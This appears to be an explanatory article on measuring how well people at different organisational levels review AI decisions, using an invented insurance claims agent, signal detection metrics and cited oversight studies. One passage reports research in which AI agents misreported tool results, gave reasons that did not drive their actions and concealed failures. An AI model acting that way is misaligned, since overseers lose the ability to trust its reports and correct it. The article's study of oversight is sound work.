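# Measuring how well people review AI decisions, from middle managers to boards

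## Who reviews AI decisions at each level of an organisation

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines what an AI system has decided, done or recorded, and has the power to change or stop it. Hospitals, employers and insurers rely on this review when they use software to make decisions about people, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A reviewer's approval does not show that the reviewer read the file closely or could have told a wrong decision from a right one.

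Most research on how people review AI decisions covers people who check one output at a time, but organisations spread the work across several levels. Frontline reviewers check individual outputs. Middle managers supervise those reviewers, handle the cases they pass up, and watch for patterns across many decisions. Executives approve a system's use, set its limits and answer for its results. Board directors oversee the executives, mostly through reports and committees. Because these four groups review different things, measuring how well one of them does it may give little information about the others.

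### One claims agent, four levels of review

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and payment systems, with little human input between steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts agents, which "pursue goals by acting", with systems that only answer or prepare information. Insurers have begun to use agents for small claims. In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, six agents plan the work, guard data security, check the customer's cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for fraud and work out the payment. A seventh, an audit agent, summarises their decisions, and a person then decides on the payment. Allianz and the AI developer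 Anthropic are now building agents for motor and health claims. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2025) considers a system that determines claim payouts riskier than one that retrieves documents.

Allianz's account of Nemo does not give the number of claims per reviewer or the time per review, so this example uses an invented insurer and round figures. The insurer's AI agent proposes a payment or a refusal on 1,000 small household claims each working day. Ten frontline reviewers check 100 claims each, or about four minutes per claim in a seven-hour day. Together they pass 20 doubtful claims a day to a middle manager, who has three hours to review them. Escalation means passing a case or a pattern to a higher level for a decision.

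| Level | What the person reviews | How many | Information | Time | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline reviewer | A single claim and the agent's proposal | 100 a day | The agent's summary, with the full file on request | About 4 minutes each | That payment or refusal |
| Middle manager | Escalated claims and error patterns | 20 claims a day and a weekly report on 5,000 | The full file, the reviewer's note, refusal rates | About 9 minutes a claim, an hour for the report | Any claim, or a batch of similar claims |
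| Executive | The agent's use, its payment ceiling, later changes | One approval, then a yearly renewal | Test results, a risk assessment, proposed limits | Half a day | The whole system, or its use for one product |
| Board committee | The executives' control of the agent | One quarterly report on about 65,000 claims | Two pages of averages and incidents | 15 minutes | Nothing directly; it can tell the executives to restrict or withdraw the agent |

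Suppose the insurer changes the terms of one product, which accounts for 50 of the 1,000 daily claims, but the agent keeps applying the old terms. It used to refuse two of those 50 claims a day and now refuses ten, so eight customers a day lose money the insurer owes them. The eight wrong refusals are spread across ten frontline reviewers, so each reviewer sees fewer than one a day on average, with a well-written summary that cites a policy clause. Only the middle manager can easily see the fault, because the product's refusal rate jumps from 4% to 20%, and only if the weekly report lists products separately. The executive approved the agent based on tests run before the terms changed. The board committee sees that the refusal rate across all products rose from 4% to 4.4% over a quarter in which the fault was present half the time, but a stormy month could also explain that rise.

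Allianz's review arrangements differ between lines of business. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, potential rejections in the Australian scheme go to experienced claims handlers. This rule sends a proposed refusal upward whether or not a frontline reviewer has doubts, which would help with the fault above but not with one that made the agent pay too much. In German pet insurance, 49.7% of Allianz's claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically, and the system routes cases to human experts when it is uncertain. No frontline reviewer decides the automated claims individually. If the system makes an error on one of them without registering uncertainty, the error has to be found through a customer's complaint or the aggregate figures that managers watch. All of this is Allianz's own account, without an independent check.

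Executives are responsible for too many AI uses to examine most of them personally. Allianz (2026) counts more than 900 registered AI use cases worldwide. Spending one hour a year on each would take a single executive about half a working year, so executives must delegate most of the examination and review what their delegates tell them. At Allianz, a Group Data and AI Trust Advisory Board advises the Board of Management. Both bodies belong to the executive level despite their names, because a German company of this type has a separate supervisory board to oversee its management. European insurance rules make the distinction between levels less clear by referring to an "administrative, management or supervisory body". The European actuaries' association welcomed the clarification of that body's accountability for AI (AAE, 2025), but the phrase alone does not establish whether executives or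 directors should do the reviewing.

### Plan, log or outcome

Even a small claim requires a series of lookups, and longer tasks can take hundreds of steps. A reviewer with four minutes has to choose what to read from the agent's plan, its log and the outcome. The plan lists the steps the agent intends to take. The log, which researchers also call a trace, records the steps it took, the tools it used and the reasons it gave. The outcome is the final result, such as a payment, a letter or a changed record.

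A reviewer who reads only the plan, the outcome or the log can miss an error. In the example of the outdated terms, the plan to check the customer's cover is sound, and the refusal letter looks like any other. The mistake appears in a single line of the log, where the agent opened the wrong version of a document. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, but a person who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

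Reviewers cannot always trust the log. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect research in which agents misreported what a tool had returned, gave reasons that did not drive their actions, or concealed failures. They add that agents produce intermediate material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop checking closely what they approve. They report that experienced software developers cope by assuming the agent will do what its plan describes. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, and its evidence on agents comes mainly from users and developers, who correspond to frontline reviewers. Managers who read weekly figures do not receive repeated approval requests themselves, but they depend on frontline reviewers who do.

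Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that the way software presents the work also affects how well people check it. Their three studies, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, each had twelve people check an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people and agent together got ten of twelve attempts wrong when they had to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. On an easier task, one participant believed a log entry saying that three items had gone into a shopping cart, when the cart held only two. The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable.

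For the third study, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (a standardised difference, Hedges' *g*, of −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only twelve participants, and its task, answering questions from the web, differs from claims handling. Still, an insurer could try a similar design, showing the reviewer the terms in force on the day of the loss beside the version that the agent read.

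Review can also happen at different times. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they oversaw agents before the first prompt, during planning, while the agent ran and after it had finished. Review afterwards is the most visible and the most studied. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists three ways a pause for review can arise: the designers fix a checkpoint in advance, the agent asks for help when it is uncertain, or the software that coordinates several agents calls in a person when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. In the claims example, an executive would approve the fixed checkpoints, and an alarm about unusual behaviour would naturally go to a middle manager.

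*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow with concrete triggers for review, much of which the agent does itself. The agent checks a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out and checks its results before reporting them, for instance after ten tool calls or five minutes of work. A person steps in when an important choice remains open and the agent asks for clarification. This saves human attention but relies on the agent to recognise which choices are important.

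### The framework of Gaube and colleagues

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a general framework for deciding who does what in overseeing AI. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and draws on psychology, law and philosophy as well as computing. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a conscientious reviewer who prevents nothing is not effective on this definition.

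A person reviewing AI decisions can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the human and machine together do better than either would separately.

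The framework divides oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight looks across many cases, often over days or weeks, and leads to retraining or redesign of the system, or to changes in the task, the staff or the organisation.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain a model.

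Overseers in every layer go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they can alert overseers in other layers. Gaube and colleagues stress that their model describes roles and that one person may fill several, so the layers do not match ranks exactly. Frontline claims reviewers belong to the real-time layer. The middle manager belongs to the real-time layer when handling escalated claims and to the systemic layer when handling the weekly figures. Supervisors in the framework's worked case on air traffic control also appear in both layers. The systemic layer also includes software developers, who may manage nobody.

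The executive fits less well because an executive's main act of review, the approval, comes before there is any operation to monitor. The systemic layer does include the power to suspend a system or narrow its use, which senior radiologists and safety teams hold in the radiology case. Gaube and colleagues touch on advance oversight when they note that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might also need guardrails before deployment. A payment ceiling on a claims agent is one such guardrail. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* develops their remark into a philosophical account of advance oversight.

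Company directors have no layer of their own. The closest in subject is compliance, where officers and regulators check whether a system follows the rules. Directors instead judge the executives who run the system, and seldom see the system itself.

The preconditions carry over to the upper levels better than the layers do. For monitoring, the overseer needs to have the relevant information, to notice it and to interpret it correctly. For intervention, the overseer needs the capability to act, which includes authority, skill and willingness, and the action has to be feasible in the circumstances. In the example of the outdated terms:

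- The frontline reviewer lacks the information, since the summary omits the version of the terms.
- The manager has it but may not notice one product's rate in a long table.
- The board committee may notice the rise and put it down to the weather.
- A frontline reviewer who does spot the fault can reverse one refusal and has no authority to halt the agent.
- The executive has that authority, but using it would leave ten people to settle 1,000 claims a day by hand.

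Reviewers may also be unwilling to review AI decisions properly. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, Langer and Sterz make the related argument that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, enough knowledge of the situation and fitting intentions. In the claims example, people closer to the board have more control but know less about the individual case. Escalating cases to higher levels and setting clear limits for lower levels connects that control with knowledge of the case.

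The framework is still conceptual. Its developers applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found it useful for exposing gaps. In the hiring case, it showed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. The developers did not measure whether reviewers working under such a scheme catch more errors.

### Evidence that a review took place and evidence that it worked

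Organisations keep plenty of evidence that reviews take place, such as sign-offs, time stamps, training certificates and committee minutes. It is harder to show that a review worked, because this requires ground truth, the correct answer against which both the decision and the review can be scored. For an insurance claim, ground truth is what the policy in force entitles the customer to, and somebody has to establish it without relying on the AI agent's summary. The management dashboards at Allianz go some way towards this by comparing AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. But if "outcome" means the sum the insurer finally paid, a reviewer who approves a wrong refusal makes the output and the outcome agree, and the dashboard shows no deviation.

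People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mitchell and colleagues list this tendency, called automation bias, among the main obstacles to overseeing agents. The bias is hard to detect when an agent is usually right. If 99 of the 100 claims a reviewer handles each day are correct, a reviewer who approves them all without reading is right 99 times and misses the one error.

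Regulators sometimes rely on human review where it is likely to be weakest. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) to national supervisors. For certain systems whose outputs nobody can fully explain, and for which no suitable alternative exists, EIOPA accepts human oversight as one measure that may compensate. Reviewers of these systems have less information than usual for judging outputs, so proof that their review catches errors matters more.

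*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is and whether the situation recovers, instead of recording that an approval step exists. Langer and colleagues name similar measures and add adherence to oversight protocols, which on its own shows only that people followed the procedure. These measures suit claims that have a right answer. An executive's approval of an agent and a director's reading of a report have no such answer to score against, so they need other methods. Minutes can show that a board committee spent its fifteen minutes on the refusal figures, but finding out whether the directors could have caught the outdated terms requires knowing that the fault was in those figures when the committee read them.

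## What a measure of review quality has to capture

The override rate, the share of all AI decisions that a reviewer changes or rejects, is the easiest figure to collect because claims software records it automatically. But it is hard to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that nobody reads the files or the AI system is nearly always right, while a high rate may come from close reading or careless rejection. To tell these explanations apart, an organisation has to know which decisions were wrong and what the reviewer did with them.

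### Catching errors and rejecting correct decisions

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for errors in AI outputs. They argue that error detection depends on sensitivity (how well the person can detect errors) and response bias (how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence). Their argument is theoretical, and it fits frontline reviewers best because they make many separate yes-or-no judgements.

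A reviewer seldom knows for certain that a decision is wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, such as a broken rule or a mismatch with an outside record, which add up until the evidence of error seems to warrant stepping in. Signal detection theory treats this evidence as a quantity that varies from case to case. Wrong decisions produce more of it on average, but some look sound and some correct decisions look suspicious, so the bell curves for wrong and correct decisions overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a personal threshold.

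Two rates describe the result:

- Hit rate (H) = wrong decisions rejected ÷ all wrong decisions
- False-alarm rate (F) = correct decisions rejected ÷ all correct decisions

From these come a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of the threshold, c:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong decisions from correct ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

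Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 120 of the wrong decisions and 490 of the correct ones. Reviewer B rejects 6.1% of decisions at random, and Reviewer C approves everything.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught, of 200 | 120 | about 12 | 0 |
| Correct decisions rejected, of 9,800 | 490 | about 598 | 0 |
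| Override rate | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 6.1% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| d′ | about 1.9 | 0 | cannot be calculated |
| Decisions handled correctly | 94.3% | 92.1% | 98.0% |

A and B have the same override rate, although A catches ten times as many errors. The share of decisions handled correctly is even more misleading, since it ranks Reviewer C, who does nothing, first. Any reviewer who looks for errors will reject some correct decisions by mistake, and because errors are so rare here, those mistakes can easily outnumber the errors caught. Four in five of A's objections are mistaken, so a manager who read only the rejected files might conclude that A was bad at the job.

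A reviewer can also change the threshold without getting any better or worse at telling decisions apart. With A's sensitivity and the same 10,000 decisions, the theory predicts these results:

| Readiness to object | Errors caught | Correct decisions rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67 | 98 | 1.65% |
| Reviewer A's | 120 | 490 | 6.1% |
| High | 171 | 1,960 | 21.3% |

Which row is best depends on what each kind of mistake costs. People can adjust their threshold to the payoffs of each outcome, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people see while attending to something else, explains in its outline of the theory. If correct handling costs nothing extra, the cheapest threshold is:

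- c = ln[(correct decisions ÷ wrong decisions) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

A's threshold of about 0.7 causes the least total harm if a missed error does about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does 50 times as much harm, the reviewer should object more readily. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the 29 misses and 1,960 false alarms in the bottom row then total 3,410 units, against 4,490 for A's 80 misses and 490 false alarms. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* applies the same reasoning to software that checks pills. A false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error, which favours software that raises alarms readily.

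An organisation should therefore report sensitivity and threshold separately. If sensitivity is low, reviewers need better information, more time or more training. If the threshold is wrong, the reason may be that executives never told reviewers how to weigh a wrongly refused customer against an hour of extra work.

One limit of the formulas is that they assume the two bell curves are equally wide. Another is that d′ cannot be calculated when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, as with Reviewer C. Analysts usually solve this second problem by adding or removing half a case, so a reviewer who catches 25 of 25 errors counts as having caught 24.5. A test must also include correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejects every file will catch every error.

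Unfairness is harder to score than inaccuracy because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out, somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a claims agent asks customers in one district for receipts twice as often as customers elsewhere. That is an error if the rule is that all districts should face the same checks, but it may not be if the rule is that checks should follow past fraud rates. Two reviewers who apply different rules will get different hit rates from the same behaviour. The pattern also appears only across many cases, so a test of unfairness detection often belongs with middle managers.

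Researchers have begun to use the theory in experiments. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applied it in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. That task resembles frontline review, but an executive's approval of a system is a single decision, and calculating d′ requires a series of judgements.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people take advice from AI use a related idea, appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. They cite Schemmer and colleagues' definition of it as people's ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and corresponds to a miss, while rejecting correct advice is under-reliance and corresponds to a false alarm. Thirteen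 of the studies measured over-reliance, and only eight measured under-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues object that these measures leave out what the person would have decided alone. Someone who accepts correct advice may have judged it well or may simply have held the same opinion already. Their alternative requires people to decide first, then see the AI's answer, and then decide again. It consists of two ratios, whose formulas He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set out:

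- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the original answer.

Suppose a reviewer makes a pay-or-refuse decision on 1,000 claims and then sees the agent's proposals, 50 of which are wrong. The reviewer had judged 30 of those 50 correctly and keeps the right answer on 18 of them, so RSR is 60%. Among the 950 correct proposals, the reviewer was wrong at first on 100 and switches to the right answer on 80, so RAIR is 80%. Both scores are respectable, but on the other 20 wrong proposals the reviewer had made the same mistake as the agent. If those pass too, the hit rate is only 18 out of 50, or 36%. RSR excludes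 these shared mistakes, so it measures whether reviewers keep a correct judgement but not whether they reach one. An insurer therefore needs the hit rate as well. The reviewer's final answers match the agent's 96% of the time in this example, but a reviewer who accepted every proposal without reading the files would match it about as often.

Raees and Papangelis also describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues, who ask whether the AI's explanation was correct, not only its advice. This matters when an agent rightly refuses a claim but cites the wrong clause. A reviewer who checks only the result would approve the refusal, and the customer would get a letter giving a false reason.

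Opinion surveys cannot replace these measures. Twenty of the 22 studies also collected ratings such as trust, confidence or mental demand, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

The evidence comes mostly from people unlike an insurer's staff. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, and 20 studies used the two-step procedure, which few workplaces follow. An insurer could hide the agent's proposal on a sample of claims until the reviewer has recorded a decision, but reviewers might then do better on the sample than on an ordinary day. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, explain that a system's output can act as an anchor, drawing attention to whatever supports it, and that deciding first may reduce this effect. Executives and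 directors could also write down a view before they read management's recommendation, though a few notes a year would be too few to calculate a reliable ratio.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

A hit rate of 20% is a reason to act, but it does not show what to change. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main aim of human oversight and argue that a person is effective at it only if four conditions hold. Checking each condition is a way to look for the cause of a low hit rate, and the last column below adds measurements that an organisation could try.

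| Condition | What it requires | What an organisation could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The share of objections that change the result; the time between an order to stop and the stop |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it | Whether the reviewer can find the policy terms in force; d′ on cases with known answers |
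| Self-control | The person can choose any available course of action and carry it through | Hit rates early and late in a shift, or after a long run of correct decisions |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests | Bonuses, targets and conflicting duties; whether objections fall when they bring extra paperwork |

Detection alone is too narrow a measure because a reviewer also needs the causal power to change outcomes. If Reviewer A flags 120 of 200 wrong decisions and a manager under pressure to clear the backlog reinstates 30 of them, the review stops only 90 errors. The organisation's hit rate is then 45%, although A's is 60%. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody takes account of what the reviewer does.

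Some features of a reviewer's job affect several conditions at once. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who feel accountable may try harder to inform themselves. But a reviewer who has to file a report after every override, and expects to struggle to justify the override, may let a doubtful decision pass. In signal detection terms, the paperwork raises the reviewer's threshold for overriding without making errors harder to see. Time pressure can reduce sensitivity by leaving too little time to read, and in extreme cases it removes causal power because the chance to intervene has passed.

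According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, so their account amounts to responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation that gives a reviewer no usable information or no real choice therefore has a weak case for blaming that reviewer afterwards. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this. Participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This evidence covers how individual overseers felt, not how well they detected errors.

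The conditions can guide questions about every level, though Sterz and colleagues define oversight as supervision of a system and directors mainly supervise people. Directors exercise causal power through executives, so a test of it would follow a board's instruction until the agent's behaviour changed. Epistemic access also differs at higher levels. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that overseers are typically either subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures, but a director may be neither.

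Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough, because the answer depends on the setting. Meeting the conditions is therefore a matter of degree, and an organisation still has to look at results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, warns that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself produce better outcomes.

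### When nobody knows the right answer

All the calculations so far assume that the ground truth is known. An insurer rarely knows it in daily work, because establishing it means investigating the claim again. Four substitutes are common, and each can distort the result.

Later outcomes, such as complaints, successful appeals and reopened claims, are easy to collect, but they miss most errors that nobody has a reason to report. Suppose all 200 wrong decisions in the earlier example are refusals, Reviewer A misses 80 of them, and a quarter of those 80 customers complain. The insurer would then know of 120 errors caught and 20 missed, and calculate a hit rate of 86% when the true rate is 60%. If the agent had overpaid customers instead, there might be no complaints at all.

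In expert re-review, an experienced person decides a sample of cases from scratch, preferably without seeing what the agent or the reviewer decided. This can find errors that customers never report, but it takes a lot of time when errors are rare. If 2% of decisions are wrong, an expert has to re-examine about 2,500 decisions to find 50 errors, which takes more than 800 hours at 20 minutes per decision.

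Even a very good expert can give a badly wrong estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. Suppose the expert recognises 90% of wrong decisions and mistakes only 2% of correct ones for errors. Among the 9,390 decisions that Reviewer A approved, the expert will identify 72 of the 80 real errors and wrongly label about 186 correct decisions as errors. Among the 610 that A rejected, the expert will label about 118 as errors. If the expert's answers are treated as ground truth, A appears to have caught 118 errors and missed 258, a hit rate of 31%. A second expert could check the disputed cases and correct many of the false error labels.

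An organisation that plants errors knows which cases it has altered, so it can measure how many of those errors reviewers catch without having to investigate what the right decisions were. But this hit rate applies only to the kinds of error it thought to plant. An insurer that plants wrong dates and wrong sums learns little about whether its reviewers would notice outdated policy terms.

Agreement between reviewers can be measured without ground truth, by having two people examine the same cases independently. It is the weakest of the four measures as evidence of quality. Two reviewers who have A's hit and false-alarm rates and make their mistakes independently would agree on about 90% of decisions. Two who each reject 6.1% of cases at random would agree on 89%, and two who approve everything would always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, and is about 0.1 for the first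 pair and zero for the random pair. But kappa cannot detect a shared mistake, such as when both reviewers trust the same misleading summary. Frequent disagreement is still informative, because when two reviewers give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong.

Higher up, the same substitutes take different forms:

| Substitute | Escalated cases and patterns (middle managers) | Approvals (executives) | Reports (boards) |
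|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Faults traced back to the weeks before anyone noticed them | Error rates after approval compared with those the executive expected | Incidents compared with what earlier board papers contained |
| Expert re-review | An analyst examines the same weekly figures | An independent team reassesses the approval file | An outside expert reads the same papers |
| Planted errors | An altered figure in a practice report | A flawed proposal in an exercise | A flawed paper in an exercise |
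| Agreement | Two managers read the same report separately | Two executives assess the same proposal separately | Directors record their views before discussion |

Outcomes become harder to interpret towards the right of the table. An approved system may work well because the executive examined it closely or because nothing happened to go wrong. Asking executives to write down the error rate they expect when they approve a system would at least make it possible to check their expectations against later records.

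### Adding up several levels

Organisations often take comfort from having several levels of review. Suppose a frontline reviewer catches 60% of errors, a middle manager 40% and an executive 20%, that each of them examines every decision, and that their mistakes are independent. The share that gets past all three is

0.40 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.192,

or 19.2%. Of 200 errors, about 38 would remain. This is much better than any one level achieves, but the calculation depends on assumptions that real organisations seldom meet.

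In the claims example, a middle manager sees only the individual claims that a frontline reviewer escalates. If errors can reach higher levels only through escalation, nobody else sees the 40% that the frontline reviewer misses, so at least 80 of the 200 errors remain, however capable the manager and the executive are. If the frontline reviewer can only raise a doubt, and a claim stops only when the manager agrees, the two levels together stop 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%, of errors, which is fewer than the 60% the frontline reviewer would stop alone.

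Reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose 30% of errors are invisible in the summary that all three people read. Individually, they can still catch 60%, 40% and 20% of all errors if they do correspondingly better on the visible ones. But together they now miss 33% of all errors, compared with 19.2% if their mistakes were independent. Laux warns in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that oversight can give a false sense of security if people fail at it systematically. Giving the manager a different source, such as the policy document itself, may therefore help more than adding another reader of the summary.

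Extra levels also reject more correct decisions. If each of three independent reviewers rejects 5% of correct decisions and any one of them can stop a payment, together they reject 14.3%, or about 1,400 of the 9,800 correct decisions in the example. Adding another reviewer will always look like an improvement if a test counts only the errors caught.

Levels can still complement each other when they look at different things. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports experiments suggesting that physicians may struggle to detect malfunctions. It proposes that hospitals and developers, with monitoring tools, may be better placed to find them at scale. The middle manager in the claims example has a similar advantage in finding the outdated policy terms. One such discovery can expose a fault behind hundreds of decisions, so how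 long the fault lasts before the manager finds it, and how much harm it does in that time, are better measures of the manager's work than a hit rate per claim. A fault that causes eight wrong refusals a day will have caused 40 if a manager finds it after five working days, and 520 if a board finds it after a 65-day quarter.

### How much a small test can prove

Suppose a frontline reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors. The hit rate is 60%, but another 50 errors would probably give a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests, is about 46% to 72%. This test is enough to show that the reviewer misses many errors, but not to reliably rank the reviewer above a colleague who caught 27.

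Pooling results across people narrows the range. If ten reviewers together catch 300 of 500 planted errors, the interval for the group is about 56% to 64%, or somewhat wider if the reviewers differ much. This helps in judging a new screen design or a shorter workload. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, an insurer would need about 350 errors before the change and 350 after it. Frontline review has enough cases for this because ten people check 1,000 claims every working day.

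Middle managers have fewer opportunities to catch faults. If a serious fault appears in the weekly figures twice a year, 50 real faults would take 25 years to accumulate. An organisation can give managers practice reports or combine the results of many managers, but planting a fault in a practice report takes much longer than altering a claim.

For an executive or a board, even a perfect score on a few tests proves little. Suppose a board catches all five faults planted in five tests. A board with a true hit rate of 55% would do that about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so 55% is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the hit rate. To show with the same confidence that its rate is at least 90%, the board would have to catch 29 faults out of 29. At one test per quarterly meeting, this would take more than seven years, by which time the directors, the executives and the AI system would probably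 all have changed.

An assessor can still learn from a single failure at these levels by examining it closely. When a board overlooks a fault, the assessor can establish whether the fault was in the board's papers, whether any director asked about it, what the executives answered and whether the board had the power to insist. These questions follow the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, and an assessor can answer them for one meeting without estimating a rate.

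## Experiments with people who check individual AI outputs

In an experiment, researchers can make sure they know which AI outputs are wrong, so they can score each acceptance and rejection without reinvestigating the case. Participants usually act as frontline reviewers, even if they manage people in their jobs.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory AI recommendations. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking, about half in Italy and half in Germany.

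The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in the two countries did two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. It gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. When the researchers checked the models, they found that between 8% and 16% of applicants were misclassified.

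That summer, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. One group saw the generic system's grades, another saw the fair system's, and a third decided without AI. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic.

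The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed the generic system as often as the fair one. They did not follow either system much. When the applicants' grades were two steps apart, the widest gap possible, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the AI recommended.

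| Average result per applicant | Chosen without AI | Chosen with generic AI | Recommended by generic AI | Chosen with fair AI | Recommended by fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: sums completed | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, participants chose no better than chance, and the AI's grades did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, however, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not keep a separate test set.

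Participants who used the generic system still picked fewer Italians. Its effect on gender is less clear. Participants without AI tended to prefer women, and the generic system pushed them towards men. The report's results chapter describes this as less discrimination against men, but its summary describes a new bias against women, as does the conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The fair system removed the preference for women but not German participants' bias against Italians, so the reviewers introduced discrimination even though the software had been designed to avoid it.

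The conference paper concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The two are harder to separate than this suggests, because the same people rejected a lot of useful advice and absorbed some of the bias that came with it. The Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems reasonable, but the pay scheme rewarded only the applicants' performance, so participants gained nothing by overriding the generic system for the sake of fairness.

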